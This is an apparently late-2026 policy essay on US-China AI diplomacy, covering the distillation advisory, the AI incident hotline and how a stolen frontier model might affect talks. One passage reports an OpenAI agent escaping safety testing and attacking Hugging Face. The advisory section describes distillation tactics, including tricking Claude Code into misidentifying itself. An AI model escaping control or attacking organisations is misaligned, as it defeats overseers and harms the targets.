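Relations were fairly calm at the time. Amanda Hsiao of the consultancy Eurasia Group described a "tactical truce" in *U.S.-China Next Generation Working Group* (2026), a collection from the National Committee on American Foreign Policy. In 2025 each government had learned how much economic pain the other could inflict through tariffs and export controls, and she expected relative stability for the rest of 2026.

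The first serious dispute over AI came in late July. According to Reuters, American officials said that Moonshot had distilled its Kimi K3 model from Anthropic's advanced model Claude Fable 5, and Bessent warned of possible sanctions. The Commerce Department was also investigating whether Moonshot and other Chinese companies were getting advanced American chips illegally. Washington was reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Beijing was considering restricting foreign users' access to Chinese models.

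Analysts thought the dispute could derail the AI talks that the two governments had planned for September. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told Reuters that Chinese retaliation could "scuttle" both the talks and Xi's meeting with Trump on 24 September. He added that the outcome would depend on how many companies Washington targeted and how harshly it punished them.

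The American side was divided. OpenAI and Anthropic had lobbied the government against cheaper Chinese models. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, replied that the leading American companies wanted the government to eliminate their open-source competition, and that the "Kimi Panic" had to stop. Chinese models accounted for about 60 per cent of the tokens, or fragments of text, that American companies processed through OpenRouter, a service that offers access to many models. Harsh measures against Chinese developers could also have hurt these American customers.

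The accusation did not stop preparations for Xi's visit. At the end of July, Bessent held high-level talks with China that also covered new boards for trade and investment, according to Axios' *Bessent sets stage for Xi visit in high-level China talk* (2026). A person familiar with the talks complained to Axios that China had spent months adopting measures that restricted lawful business, and said further escalation would have "consequences".

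### The advisory of 8 September

On 7 September, reporters asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry about news that AI talks might take place within weeks. Spokeswoman Mao Ning replied that the two sides were in contact about AI, as 邵 and 冯 (2026) reported in *外交部：中美双方就AI问题保持着沟通*. The next day, the NSA, CISA and the FBI published their joint advisory on distillation.

The NSA, CISA and the FBI alleged that six named companies had extracted "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges/requests" from the leading American models since at least late 2024.

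| Company | Period | American models it allegedly distilled |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models |
| Moonshot AI | Since at least mid-2025 | Claude Fable 5 for Kimi K3, GPT-4o for Kimi K2, and others |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Several Claude models and GPT-5 |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude and Gemini models |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude and GPT models |
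| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus |

The agencies argued that distillation was the core of these companies' development strategy, rather than a supplement to their own research. They called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it left out the true cost of the data the company had taken from American models.

They also described the companies' methods. Some requests were designed to make a model reveal its chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning it writes before answering, which is valuable for training another model to reason. If an American company blocked one route to its models, software automatically switched to another. The Chinese companies also checked whether the Americans had begun to spoil the answers on purpose. MiniMax allegedly tried to trick Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into treating itself as a MiniMax product.

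This is a lot of detail for a public accusation, but most of it concerns what the companies took. The agencies' profiles of DeepSeek and Moonshot, the longest of the six, list the models and skills involved but don't explain how the agencies traced the requests to them. The American developers' usage records are a likely source. Those developers compete with the accused companies, which is a reason to want to see the records, though it does not make them false.

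Some of the details also look careless. The agencies dated DeepSeek's campaign from late 2024 to mid-2025 and said that it had helped to train R1, which was released in early 2025. But their list of the models DeepSeek distilled includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. The agencies may have been thinking of later DeepSeek models. Their list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published for anyone to use. The main allegation is still plausible, but these problems would help a Chinese official who wanted to dispute it.

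In their advisory, the agencies publicly accused Chinese companies but were much more cautious about the Chinese government. They wrote that the companies had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness" and gave no reason for that assessment alongside the phrase. A government can know what its companies are doing without having ordered it, paid for it or received anything from it.

Beijing replied on 9 September, when Mao Ning urged Washington to avoid "unfounded accusations or smears" and said that China's progress in AI came from self-reliance (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). The ministry also said that the United States and China, as major AI powers, should strengthen their cooperation. Beijing thus invited further talks, whereas in 2014 it had accompanied its denial by suspending the Cyber Working Group.

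Bessent did not treat the accusation as a reason to stop talking to Beijing either. On the day of the advisory, he told an audience in Dallas that the Chinese "distill our models and they can never get ahead of us". In May he had given the American lead as his reason for talking to Beijing about AI at all, and the Dallas remark fits that position. If Chinese companies have to copy American models, the United States must be ahead.

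### New York and the White House

On 20 September, twelve days after the advisory, Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. They spent much of the meeting on trade but also discussed AI, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Bessent called the meeting "very successful", according to CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026).

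Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry called this the two countries' first dialogue on AI under their trade consultation mechanism. They had also discussed AI in Geneva in 2024, but separately from the trade talks. In New York the same people negotiated on AI, tariffs and the extension of the trade truce.

Because Bessent and He handle both AI and trade, a negotiator who walks out over AI has to face the same counterpart the next time tariffs come up. Neither side can therefore break off the AI talks as easily as Beijing left the Cyber Working Group. But a breakdown in the trade talks could now end the AI dialogue too. Another drawback is that neither man is an AI specialist, and the Americans had complained in 2024 that the Chinese delegation had too few specialists.

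Bessent told CNBC that the two sides had agreed on a formal dialogue, including a hotline for AI safety incidents. He wanted them to agree on the main risks, such as AI agents that escape human control and hackers or other groups that do not work for a state. He expected senior officials to meet again in Shenzhen in about two months, according to *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報.

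Xi arrived in Washington on 23 September. Roytburg (2026) recounts in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the two presidents described their aims differently. Trump had just told the United Nations that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On the morning of the summit, he wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. A few hours later, Xi stood beside him and said that AI must always remain under human control. Roytburg concludes that the administration's public statements and private diplomacy did not fully match.

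The two governments then announced the 2026 AI dialogue and the incident channel, and promised another exchange by November. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that they did not make clear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. The White House said both leaders had chosen the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but Beijing did not adopt it.

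At the wider summit, the presidents extended the trade truce by two months, and the two sides planned to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. In *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, Wu (2026) found no major breakthroughs, though some experts valued working groups that might stop a problem from escalating.

Neither of the AI commitments concerned distillation. If Bessent hoped his July threat of sanctions would produce a pledge like the one Xi made in 2015, the threat failed. Such a pledge would have been hard to write because both governments regard distillation as a normal technique. They would have had to agree on when buying access to a model and learning from its answers becomes theft.

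Two days after the summit results came out, Guo Jiakun said that China was willing to keep talking with the United States through their intergovernmental dialogue. When reporters asked whether the dialogue was enough to govern AI worldwide, he answered that the United Nations should be the main forum, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). China had taken the same position in Geneva.

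### Shenzhen

On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York that the next summit, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue. He hoped it would help "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times. He expected the two sides to compare their methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in charge. He also warned against "illusions" about how far their interests differed.

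Most of the other news from the speech was about trade. Bessent said that Washington wanted to "de-risk, not to decouple" and pointed out that the countries' leaders had never met so often in one year, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). The Chinese ambassador, Xie Feng, told the same audience that both countries would gain from cooperation. Sedensky's *Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls for more balanced US-China trade ties* (2026) reported that the truce was due to expire in January and that Greer had just pressed He Lifeng in a video call to keep China's promises on farm purchases and rare earths.

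A week later, the governments still had not said who would staff the incident channel, what they would report or what should happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, worried that without shared criteria one side might mistake a technical failure for an attack. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested starting with nonsensitive technical information, but thought distrust could hinder even that.

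Two new disputes arose before the summit, one over new American restrictions on advanced AI chips and the other over alleged espionage.

Trump and Xi still met for an hour on 19 November. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Ng (2026) describes a warm occasion. Xi welcomed Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012. Trump told him that as long as the two of them were in charge, "we are never going to have a problem".

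The results on AI fell short of what Bessent's speech had suggested. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi's call for more coordination against AI's safety risks but mentions no session of the dialogue and no new AI agreement. Trump again opposed global rules on AI at the wider Asia-Pacific meeting. China's Foreign Ministry reported that he called for cooperation on "super intelligence" but described no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

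It is therefore unclear whether the exchange promised for November took place. As of 17 November, the governments had not announced a separate date for it. Officials may have counted the leaders' conversation as the exchange, or met without publicity. If they did neither, they missed their first deadline, and nothing suggests the distillation dispute was the reason.

The nearest thing to an agreed minimum guardrail is the commitment Bessent described after the summit, to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne attributes it to him alone. In the Chinese account, Xi's remark about human control is broader and does not mention the armed forces. A joint text, like the matching statements on nuclear weapons from Lima in 2024, would be stronger evidence that both leaders understood the commitment the same way.

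Bessent threatened sanctions in July, but Washington does not seem to have imposed them on any of the six companies. It did impose sanctions in October over Linwei Ding's theft from Google, and the Shenzhen summit went ahead a month later. This is weak evidence that talks can survive sanctions on small companies and investors, but Beijing might react quite differently to sanctions on Alibaba.

The chip restrictions did not prevent the summit, and it is too early to tell what else they will change. Loosening such controls had been one of Xi's main requests in September, so the new ones are a setback for him. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) counted them among the main threats to the truce, along with the unfinished tariff deal and political change in Washington. The restrictions may also lead to more distillation, because a developer short of chips has more reason to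 save computing power by learning from someone else's model.

### Why the talks went ahead

Trade best explains why the meetings continued. When the agencies published their advisory, the truce was due to expire on 10 November, and Washington was still waiting for Chinese rare earth shipments to return to normal. Cancelling the New York talks over distillation would also have cancelled a round of trade negotiations. Neither government had an obvious reason to do that for the sake of six companies that could all keep selling their models.

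The two governments probably added AI to the agenda because they feared the newest models, not because of trade. When Bessent discussed the talks in May, he mentioned Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model, and expected similar "step function" gains, or sudden jumps in ability, from Google and OpenAI. The Treasury was then helping the 11 largest American banks fix weaknesses that such models might exploit.

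The breach at Hugging Face, a New York company that hosts AI models, made that fear more concrete. In July an OpenAI agent escaped during safety testing and attacked the company. Hugging Face tried to defend itself with closed American models, but their safeguards blocked the requests, so it used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from Z.AI. American agencies accused Z.AI of distillation less than two months later.

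The breach came too late to explain the May agreement, but it may have helped turn a general plan for talks into a promise of an incident channel. In the September interview about the hotline, Bessent blamed OpenAI's management for the attack and said the AI companies could slow down whenever they liked. A runaway agent is easier for the two governments to discuss than distillation, since neither has to accuse the other.

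There is less evidence that Trump shared this fear. He spoke about beating China and avoiding regulation, while his Treasury secretary negotiated the channel. Xi's motives are also hard to establish. He may have worried about the same risks, but he also wanted looser chip controls. Taking part in safety talks let him appear responsible while American leaders argued about guardrails. The dialogue suited both presidents, and neither had to restrict his own country's developers.

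### 2014 and 2026 compared

| | Cyber Working Group, 2014 | AI dialogue, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who was accused | Five serving army officers | Six companies, with the government "likely" aware |
| Legal form | Criminal indictment with 31 counts | Advisory from three agencies |
| Demand | Washington had asked China to stop commercial hacking; Beijing wanted the charges withdrawn | Advice to American companies; a separate threat of sanctions in July |
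| Value of the talks | Few results; the Americans wanted them more | No results yet, but part of trade talks that both sides wanted |
| Leaders' involvement | Diplomats ran the group | Trump and Xi set up the dialogue and met three times by November |
| Effect | China suspended the group the same day | The talks began in the planned month |

The 2014 accusation implicated the Chinese state through its own soldiers, and Beijing could hardly ignore it. In 2026 Beijing could defend six companies without having to explain any Chinese official's actions. The accusation was still embarrassing because two of the six, Alibaba and DeepSeek, are among China's best-known technology companies.

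The legal form also mattered afterwards. The 2014 charges stayed in force and made it harder to revive the Cyber Working Group, but an advisory has no such lasting effect on the accused. The agencies addressed their immediate recommendations to American AI companies, and Beijing did not need Washington to withdraw anything before the next meeting.

The threat of sanctions was the part of the dispute most likely to do damage. It came from Bessent, who was also running the talks. His department would normally impose such sanctions, and he could weigh them against whatever he hoped to get from He Lifeng. The 2014 charges came from prosecutors who had no talks to protect, although senior officials had approved their plan.

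All of these differences favoured the talks in 2026, so the comparison cannot show which of them mattered most. Trade talks continued after the APT10 charges of 2018, which suggests that even an indictment implicating the Chinese state need not stop talks that both sides value. But Beijing has not yet had to decide whether to continue a dialogue it values after being directly accused of stealing the technology under discussion.

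### How the predictions did

As the blame game model implied, Washington softened its accusation while it valued dialogue. In September it blamed companies instead of the state and left out sanctions. The model also implied that Washington would speak out sooner once others had made a theft public, and Anthropic and OpenAI had already made similar accusations.

The timing fits the model less well, because the agencies published their most detailed accusation about distillation sixteen days before a summit that the president wanted. If the White House had cared only about protecting the talks, it could have asked the agencies to wait until October. Perhaps officials judged that Beijing would tolerate an advisory about companies, or perhaps nobody coordinated the date. The timing would be clear evidence against the model only if the agencies had directly accused the Chinese state.

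Beijing behaved much as the survey research suggested it would. It protested in strong but general terms, set no public condition for the talks, and accepted commitments that it could describe as mutual. The result also fits the idea that Xi would find it hard to abandon a dialogue he had personally agreed to, but it does not really test that idea, because the advisory put little pressure on him to leave.

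Triolo's warning has not been disproved either, because he expected trouble if Washington punished enough companies severely enough, and it apparently punished none of the six. The talks survived a mild accusation that American officials had worded themselves, which is an example of the selection effect.

The story about Huang is a partial exception, because it reached the public through the press and neither government is known to have planned its release. The summit still took place within days of his resignation. But the American government had not publicly accused anyone, Bessent left the matter out of his speech, and there was no known theft for Beijing to explain. The case shows that a summit can go ahead despite an unplanned espionage scandal, but it is weak evidence of what would happen if an unplanned disclosure concerned a stolen model.

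## If a theft of frontier weights were revealed

As of early December 2026, no government is known to have confirmed that a state stole the weights of a frontier model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research on AI risks, found no confirmed public case of weight theft up to December 2025. The main accusations since then have concerned distillation, which means copying a model through its answers. In February 2026 Google reported an increase in such attempts on its models but had seen no direct attacks on frontier models by advanced persistent threats, which are skilled and often state-backed hacking groups, according to SecurityBrief UK's *Google warns of AI model theft & state-backed misuse* (2026).

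A theft may still have happened in secret. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice. A company or government that does notice has reasons to keep quiet. Break-ins at AI companies are clearly possible. *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* (Harjas, 2026) describes how the security startup Hacktron took over two employee accounts at OpenAI in July, and concludes that a state's hackers could easily steal such companies' secrets. That may be true, but nobody reported that Hacktron reached any weights, which a company can guard more closely than employee accounts.

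### How it would differ from earlier thefts

Most of the material in earlier disputes had limited use by itself. Chinese engineers with a stolen warhead design would still have had to build the warhead, and a steel company's emails about a negotiation lose their value when the negotiation ends. But stolen weights work as soon as someone loads them onto suitable computers. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, points out that the thief would get the model's abilities without doing the research, and could also remove its safeguards and pass it on.

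Nobody can recall copied weights, either. In 2023, someone leaked the weights of Meta's first Llama model, which the company had been sending only to approved researchers. Meta asked websites to take the files down, but copies kept circulating.

Situational Awareness' *Lock down the labs* exaggerates when it compares the theft of weights to the Nazis getting an exact duplicate of every atomic bomb made at Los Alamos. A frontier model needs many advanced chips and goes out of date as newer models appear. *AI Security Priorities* warns that a theft could erase "potentially years of technological advantage", but the American lead may be shorter than that. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI industry secure unreleased models is a national security priority* cites expert estimates, made after the success of China's DeepSeek, that Chinese AI was only 7 to 10 months behind. If so, stealing a model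 that is already on sale would save China less than a year. The article argues that the more serious danger is the theft of unreleased models, which could strengthen China's military.

The chip shortage would also limit what China could do with a stolen copy. AsiaOne reported that the H200, a second-tier product, is the most advanced Nvidia chip Chinese buyers can get under licence, and that Washington restricted their use of rented computers abroad in November. So China might be unable to offer a stolen model to millions of customers, but an intelligence agency would need far fewer chips to use it to find weaknesses in American networks.

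The US government already treats some models as security assets. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to the Fable and Mythos models. It later lifted the controls on Fable 5 but kept the more capable Mythos 5 limited to approved American users, according to MacCarthy and Schonander. A Chinese theft of Mythos would defeat that policy as well as harm Anthropic.

This makes it harder to say which rule the theft would break. The 2015 pledge covers only theft meant to help companies, and China could say it wanted the model for its armed forces. Washington accepts that governments spy for national security, and its own agencies might well steal a Chinese model if they could, so it would need a different objection. The most convincing one is probably that a model is a working tool, which anyone could use to do harm if the thief lost control of it.

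Proving who was responsible would also be difficult. A company's records might show that a large file had left its network, but tracing the file to a particular ministry could require intercepted messages or an informant. If Washington published that evidence, Beijing would learn which of its communications the Americans were reading and could look for the informant.

Comparing the suspected copy's answers with the original's would not show whether the weights were stolen, because a distilled model also answers like its source. Developers can hide identifying patterns in a model, but investigators would have to query the copy to find them, and an intelligence agency that held the copy would have no reason to let them. Attribution may also be getting harder in general. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) argues that AI is making Chinese cyberattacks harder to detect and punish.

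### Why disclosure might end the talks

Congress would want to punish China. According to CNAS (2026), the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act in April 2026, when the dispute concerned only distillation. Another proposal, published in Just Security, called for using existing legal powers against distillation in escalating stages. The demands would be stronger if the Chinese state had stolen weights.

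The Nvidia affair shows how quickly such pressure can build, even when the facts are in doubt. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026 after the New York Times reported that US intelligence believed China's Ministry of State Security had recruited a businesswoman close to him. Her alleged task was to gather information about him and perhaps influence the company's position on chip sales. Members of Congress from both parties used the story to demand tighter export limits, according to *Nvidia scandal puts US-China AI rivalry under spotlight ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). The Commerce Department tightened its chip rules three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen.

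Beijing might respond to new penalties by leaving the talks. In September it warned of "countermeasures" if Washington tried to constrain Chinese models, according to Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*. Xiao (2026), of Tsinghua University in Beijing, feared in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that a cycle of retaliation could undermine the dialogue, and advised both governments not to impose sanctions or technology restrictions just before a meeting.

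But a president who wants the talks can resist some of this pressure. The Irish Times' *An untimely spy scandal* (2026) correctly judged beforehand that the Nvidia affair was unlikely to derail the Shenzhen meeting. Mollman's *Trump Open to Nvidia's Huang Return* (2026) reports that Trump told reporters he did not know whether the woman was a spy. Bessent said after the meeting that the allegations had not come up with Xi. A president who publicly doubts his own agencies can keep a meeting on track, but he also weakens any demand based on their evidence.

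Some people who want to be tough on China also want to keep talking to it. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, favours stricter export controls but thinks they would not rule out cooperation on safety.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, similarly wants Washington to coordinate with China on safety while keeping US export controls. He heads Anthropic, whose models Chinese companies have allegedly distilled more than once.

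The president's freedom has limits, however. The law that Washington used against Linwei Ding's company makes sanctions mandatory. Officials would struggle to explain why it did not apply to the theft of a frontier model, and Congress could pass a stricter law if they tried to avoid applying it.

Beijing would almost certainly deny the theft, as it has denied nearly every American accusation. It denied stealing trade secrets even while it negotiated the 2015 agreement. A denial blocks talks only if Washington insists on a confession or Beijing insists on a retraction, as Beijing did in 2014.

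The AI dialogue would still be more awkward than the trade talks that survived earlier espionage charges. American officials would be discussing the safety of advanced models with a government they had just accused of stealing one. Chinese officials could not explain how they were guarding the copy without admitting they had it.

Many Americans would also ask why their government was sharing safety methods with a country they considered a thief. The Cox Report raised the same suspicion about the nuclear laboratory exchanges, which ended even though there was no evidence that they had leaked the warhead secrets. Chinese officials have their own fears. Xiao reports that a Chinese vulnerability database identified what it called a backdoor in Claude, and that Alibaba then banned its staff from using the model.

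### Topics that rivals can discuss safely

How much a safety exchange gives away depends on its subject. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) describes four risks. Joint research could make everyone's models more capable, including in dangerous ways, help a rival catch up, expose national security secrets, or give a partner the chance to do deliberate harm.

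They give examples of how this might happen. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, makes models safer but also more useful. Tests of whether a model can help build biological or nuclear weapons involve sensitive information about those weapons. A partner who helps write shared software could hide a backdoor in it.

Bucknall and colleagues find that verification (technical ways to check what another party says about its AI systems) and shared protocols (agreed procedures) may be particularly suitable subjects. They do not claim that these are the best subjects overall, because they did not compare the benefits of working on each.

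Bessent's plan to exchange methods for testing models before release involves some information that is safer to share and some that is riskier. The two sides could discuss when a developer should test a model, who should check the results and what should delay a release. They would have to leave out many of the test questions, because a good test of knowledge about nerve agents, for example, contains material that a weapons maker would want.

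A theft would change the list in two ways. American officials could no longer say much about how companies protect their weights, since that could help the thief steal again. But they might have more reason to explain how to keep a powerful model under control, because China would now be running an American one. The United States did something comparable in the early 1960s, when it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Bucknall and colleagues say this was possible because both countries clearly gained from preventing accidents and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets.

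Few AI safety methods are so easy to separate from the technology they protect. Advice on controlling a stolen model could also make it more useful to the thieves. Even a subject that is technically safe to discuss may be impossible to defend in Congress, and Bucknall and colleagues did not set out to measure that political risk.

### Why disclosure might produce an agreement

A theft could also give both governments a new reason to cooperate, because both countries would be guarding the same model and criminals could steal it from whichever was less careful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that stolen weights would pose risks similar to those of openly published models, potentially without any of the protections. Washington and Beijing already say they worry about this kind of misuse. In May, Bessent said the planned protocol should ensure that "nonstate actors don't get a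 hold of these models". Xiao considers misuse by such groups the most promising subject for early cooperation.

However, even without an agreement, Beijing would want to keep a stolen model from criminals, foreign spies and probably most Chinese companies. Chinese developers also publish the weights of strong models for anyone to download, so a stolen model adds to the danger only while it is more capable than the best published models or has abilities they lack.

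A disclosure would also give Washington leverage. Washington could threaten sanctions on the agency responsible or on any company that used the stolen model, and offer to hold back in return for a promise from Beijing. Two events around the end of 2026 would serve as deadlines, as Xi's visit did in 2015. AsiaOne reported that Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, and the trade truce expires in January.

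But China can also make threats. It showed in 2025 how much damage it could do by restricting rare earth exports. Bessent's threat of sanctions in July 2026 brought no public pledge on distillation. Washington also wants to keep the truce, so Beijing might doubt that the US would impose sanctions severe enough to end the truce.

The 2015 agreement is the best precedent, because Xi made a promise to avoid sanctions that China had long resisted making. But he was probably already curbing the hackers involved, and he gave up little by making the promise. Frontier weights are worth far more than most of the files in the 2014 indictment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading closed model at hundreds of millions of dollars, so a promise not to steal such models would be harder to keep.

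Whether Trump would want a deal is also uncertain, since he opposes rules that might slow American developers. But a ban on stealing weights would not slow them, so he might find it easier to accept than most other AI agreements.

The two countries could interrupt talks and still reach an agreement, as they did in 2014 and 2015. But after a weight theft, the incident channel might be out of use in the months when the stolen model was newest and most dangerous.

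### What scenarios and games assume

In *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast that Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues published in April 2025, China steals the weights of the leading American model in early 2027. The company tells the White House, which orders cyberattacks on China's main AI developer. The attacks do little damage, and both countries move military forces around Taiwan. The two governments later make a deal in both of the story's endings, but for reasons other than the theft.

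The scenario was written to show how a race to build superhuman AI might unfold, not to study diplomacy, and the theft in it leads to a mostly secret contest between governments. It therefore offers little evidence about how a public accusation would affect an existing dialogue.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that spying could help keep the peace. Rival states, they say, can find out about each other's most dangerous AI projects and sabotage them fairly easily, so each state should expect its rivals to disable any project that seems to threaten them. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it could restrain a race without long treaty negotiations.

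On this theory, the discovery of a Chinese spy in an American laboratory would be alarming but normal. The American response could be more dangerous than the theft. After a public scandal, companies would presumably tighten security, which would also make covert sabotage harder. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to sabotage, deterrence would depend on the threat of missile attacks and be dangerously unstable. But better security would also prevent further thefts. Neither work tests whether governments would behave this way.

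Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game in which players act as governments and AI companies. In a 2024 paper, its organisers reviewed 43 games they ran over four years. Players repeatedly reached international agreements but had trouble making them last, and cybersecurity often played a critical part. This fits the idea that rivals can cooperate during a race, but the organisers did not isolate the effect of revealing a theft.

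These scenarios and games are not strong evidence about real talks. A scenario's writers decide what happens next, and a game's designers decide how easy it is to steal a model and how much a player gains from it. Players spend a few hours on decisions that would take officials months, and they do not have to face voters or Congress. The organisers' conclusions also rest largely on what they noticed while running the games.

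A more useful exercise would have former American and Chinese officials play the same crisis many times, with the theft made public in some rounds chosen at random. Researchers could then compare how often the talks broke down with and without disclosure, although the players would know it was a game and might act differently in a real crisis.

### Counting the earlier episodes

One could estimate the risk from past disputes. The table lists fifteen public disputes over spying since 1999 and what happened to the official contacts most at risk.

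| Year | Dispute | Talks or contacts | Immediate outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Nuclear secrets | Laboratory exchanges | Stopped |
| 2013 | Mandiant report | None yet on cyber issues | New working group |
| 2013 | Snowden disclosures | Cyber Working Group | Went ahead |
| 2014 | Charges against five officers | Cyber Working Group | Suspended |
| 2015 | Trade secrets and a threat of sanctions | Xi's state visit | New agreement |
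| 2018 | APT10 charges | Trade talks | Went ahead |
| 2020 | Equifax charges | Trade deal reviews | Went ahead |
| 2021 | Exchange hack | Sherman's visit | Went ahead |
| 2023 | Balloon | Blinken's visit | Postponed |
| 2023 | Email hack | Raimondo's visit | Went ahead |
| 2024 | APT31 charges | Geneva AI meeting | Went ahead |
| 2024 | Telecoms hacks | Lima summit | Went ahead |
| 2025 | China's charge over its time centre | Trump–Xi meeting | Went ahead |
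| 2026 | Distillation advisory | AI dialogue | Went ahead |
| 2026 | Nvidia affair | Shenzhen summit | Went ahead |

Three of the fifteen disputes interrupted talks, two came before a new forum or agreement, and ten had no obvious effect on whether the talks took place. That suggests a 20 per cent risk of interruption, but the figure depends heavily on which cases are included.

| Rule for counting | Disputes | Interruptions | Share |
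|---|---|---|---|
| Include everything | 15 | 3 | 20% |
| Leave out the balloon, which was not a technology theft | 14 | 2 | 14% |
| Count only talks that had not resumed a year later, and leave out 2026 | 13 | 2 | 15% |
| Include only talks on the same subject as the accusation | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| Also require an accusation against the Chinese state | 2 | 2 | 100% |

The four cases in the fourth row are the nuclear exchanges, the Cyber Working Group in 2013 and again in 2014, and the AI dialogue in 2026. The last row keeps only the nuclear exchanges and the 2014 indictment. These two most resemble a state theft of weights, and the talks stopped both times. But the embassy bombing also helped to end the nuclear exchanges, and excluding them for that reason would leave only one case.

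Other choices are just as debatable. The reviews of the Phase One trade deal lapsed within a year of the Equifax charges, though probably for other reasons. Counting that lapse as an interruption would raise the third row from 15 to 23 per cent. The 2014 suspension and the 2015 agreement could also be two stages of one dispute, which would count as both an interruption and a success.

Even without these problems, the sample is too small to estimate the risk precisely. If the fifteen disputes were a random sample, three interruptions would be consistent with a true risk of between about 4 and 48 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. Two interruptions in two cases would be consistent with any risk above about 16 per cent.

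The cases are not a random sample, because of the selection effect. Adding five forgotten accusations that interrupted nothing would lower the first figure from 20 to 15 per cent. Most importantly, no case on the list involves stolen weights. The count shows that public accusations usually leave talks intact and that the two closest cases are exceptions, but it cannot be used to estimate the probability that the AI dialogue would be interrupted.

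### What an agreement could contain

The simplest agreement would be a pledge that neither government will steal the other country's model weights or knowingly help anyone else do so. It would have to cover theft for any purpose, because a pledge limited to theft for commercial advantage would let China keep a stolen model for its army. Paul Triolo has suggested that the dialogue could set "red lines" on several subjects, including model theft.

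The pledge would be very hard to verify. Security companies could count attempted break-ins, as FireEye did after 2015, but they would miss the most skilful ones. AI companies could hide identifying patterns in their weights and plant decoy files to catch thieves. These methods might expose a violation, but they could not prove that a government was keeping the pledge. There seems to be no published proposal for a better method.

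MacCarthy and Schonander think red lines are too much to expect at this stage and want the two governments just to exchange technical practices. American intelligence agencies would object because Washington has always refused to limit spying for national security. They might give up little by making the pledge while the best Chinese models are free to download, but that could change. Beijing might ask for looser chip controls in return for giving up the more valuable target. Supporters of mutual assured AI malfunction could argue that a government needs spies in its rival's laboratories to know when a project has become dangerous.

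The two governments could also promise to warn each other when someone steals powerful weights. A warning might describe the model's dangerous abilities and the likely thief without revealing how the model works. They could send it through the incident channel, although EconoTimes reports that Bessent has described the channel as a way for each side to report serious incidents involving its own models. The governments would have to decide which side should report trouble with an American model running in China. With the emergency contact points Xiao proposes in the relevant agencies, they would at least know whom to call.

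Neither government could be sure that the other was reporting every loss. It might discover an unreported loss later, if the stolen model was offered for sale or used in an attack. Domestic rules could help by requiring companies to keep records and report losses to their own government. Amodei says that Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators who have access similar to employees'. Such evaluators might confirm that a company had reported a theft, but only to authorities they were allowed to talk to.

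A duty to warn works best when the thief is a criminal group. If the thief is the other government, it learns from the warning that the victim has noticed the theft. Critics could also object that each report would reveal weaknesses in the victim's defences. The two governments could partly address this by exempting suspected state thefts from the automatic duty, but those are the thefts most likely to cause a crisis.

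The least ambitious option may be joint action to keep dangerous models away from criminals and terrorists. Each government could require websites to remove stolen weights, make cloud companies check who is renting large numbers of chips, and help the other's police. Xiao also suggests voluntary lists of AI-enabled cyber activities that both sides consider unacceptable and of infrastructure that nobody should attack.

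Investigators could check some of this fairly easily by looking for stolen files online, or by trying to rent computing power under a false name to see whether the provider stopped them. Private servers and criminal markets would be harder to inspect. Investigators would also have difficulty telling an independent criminal from a contractor working secretly for an intelligence agency.

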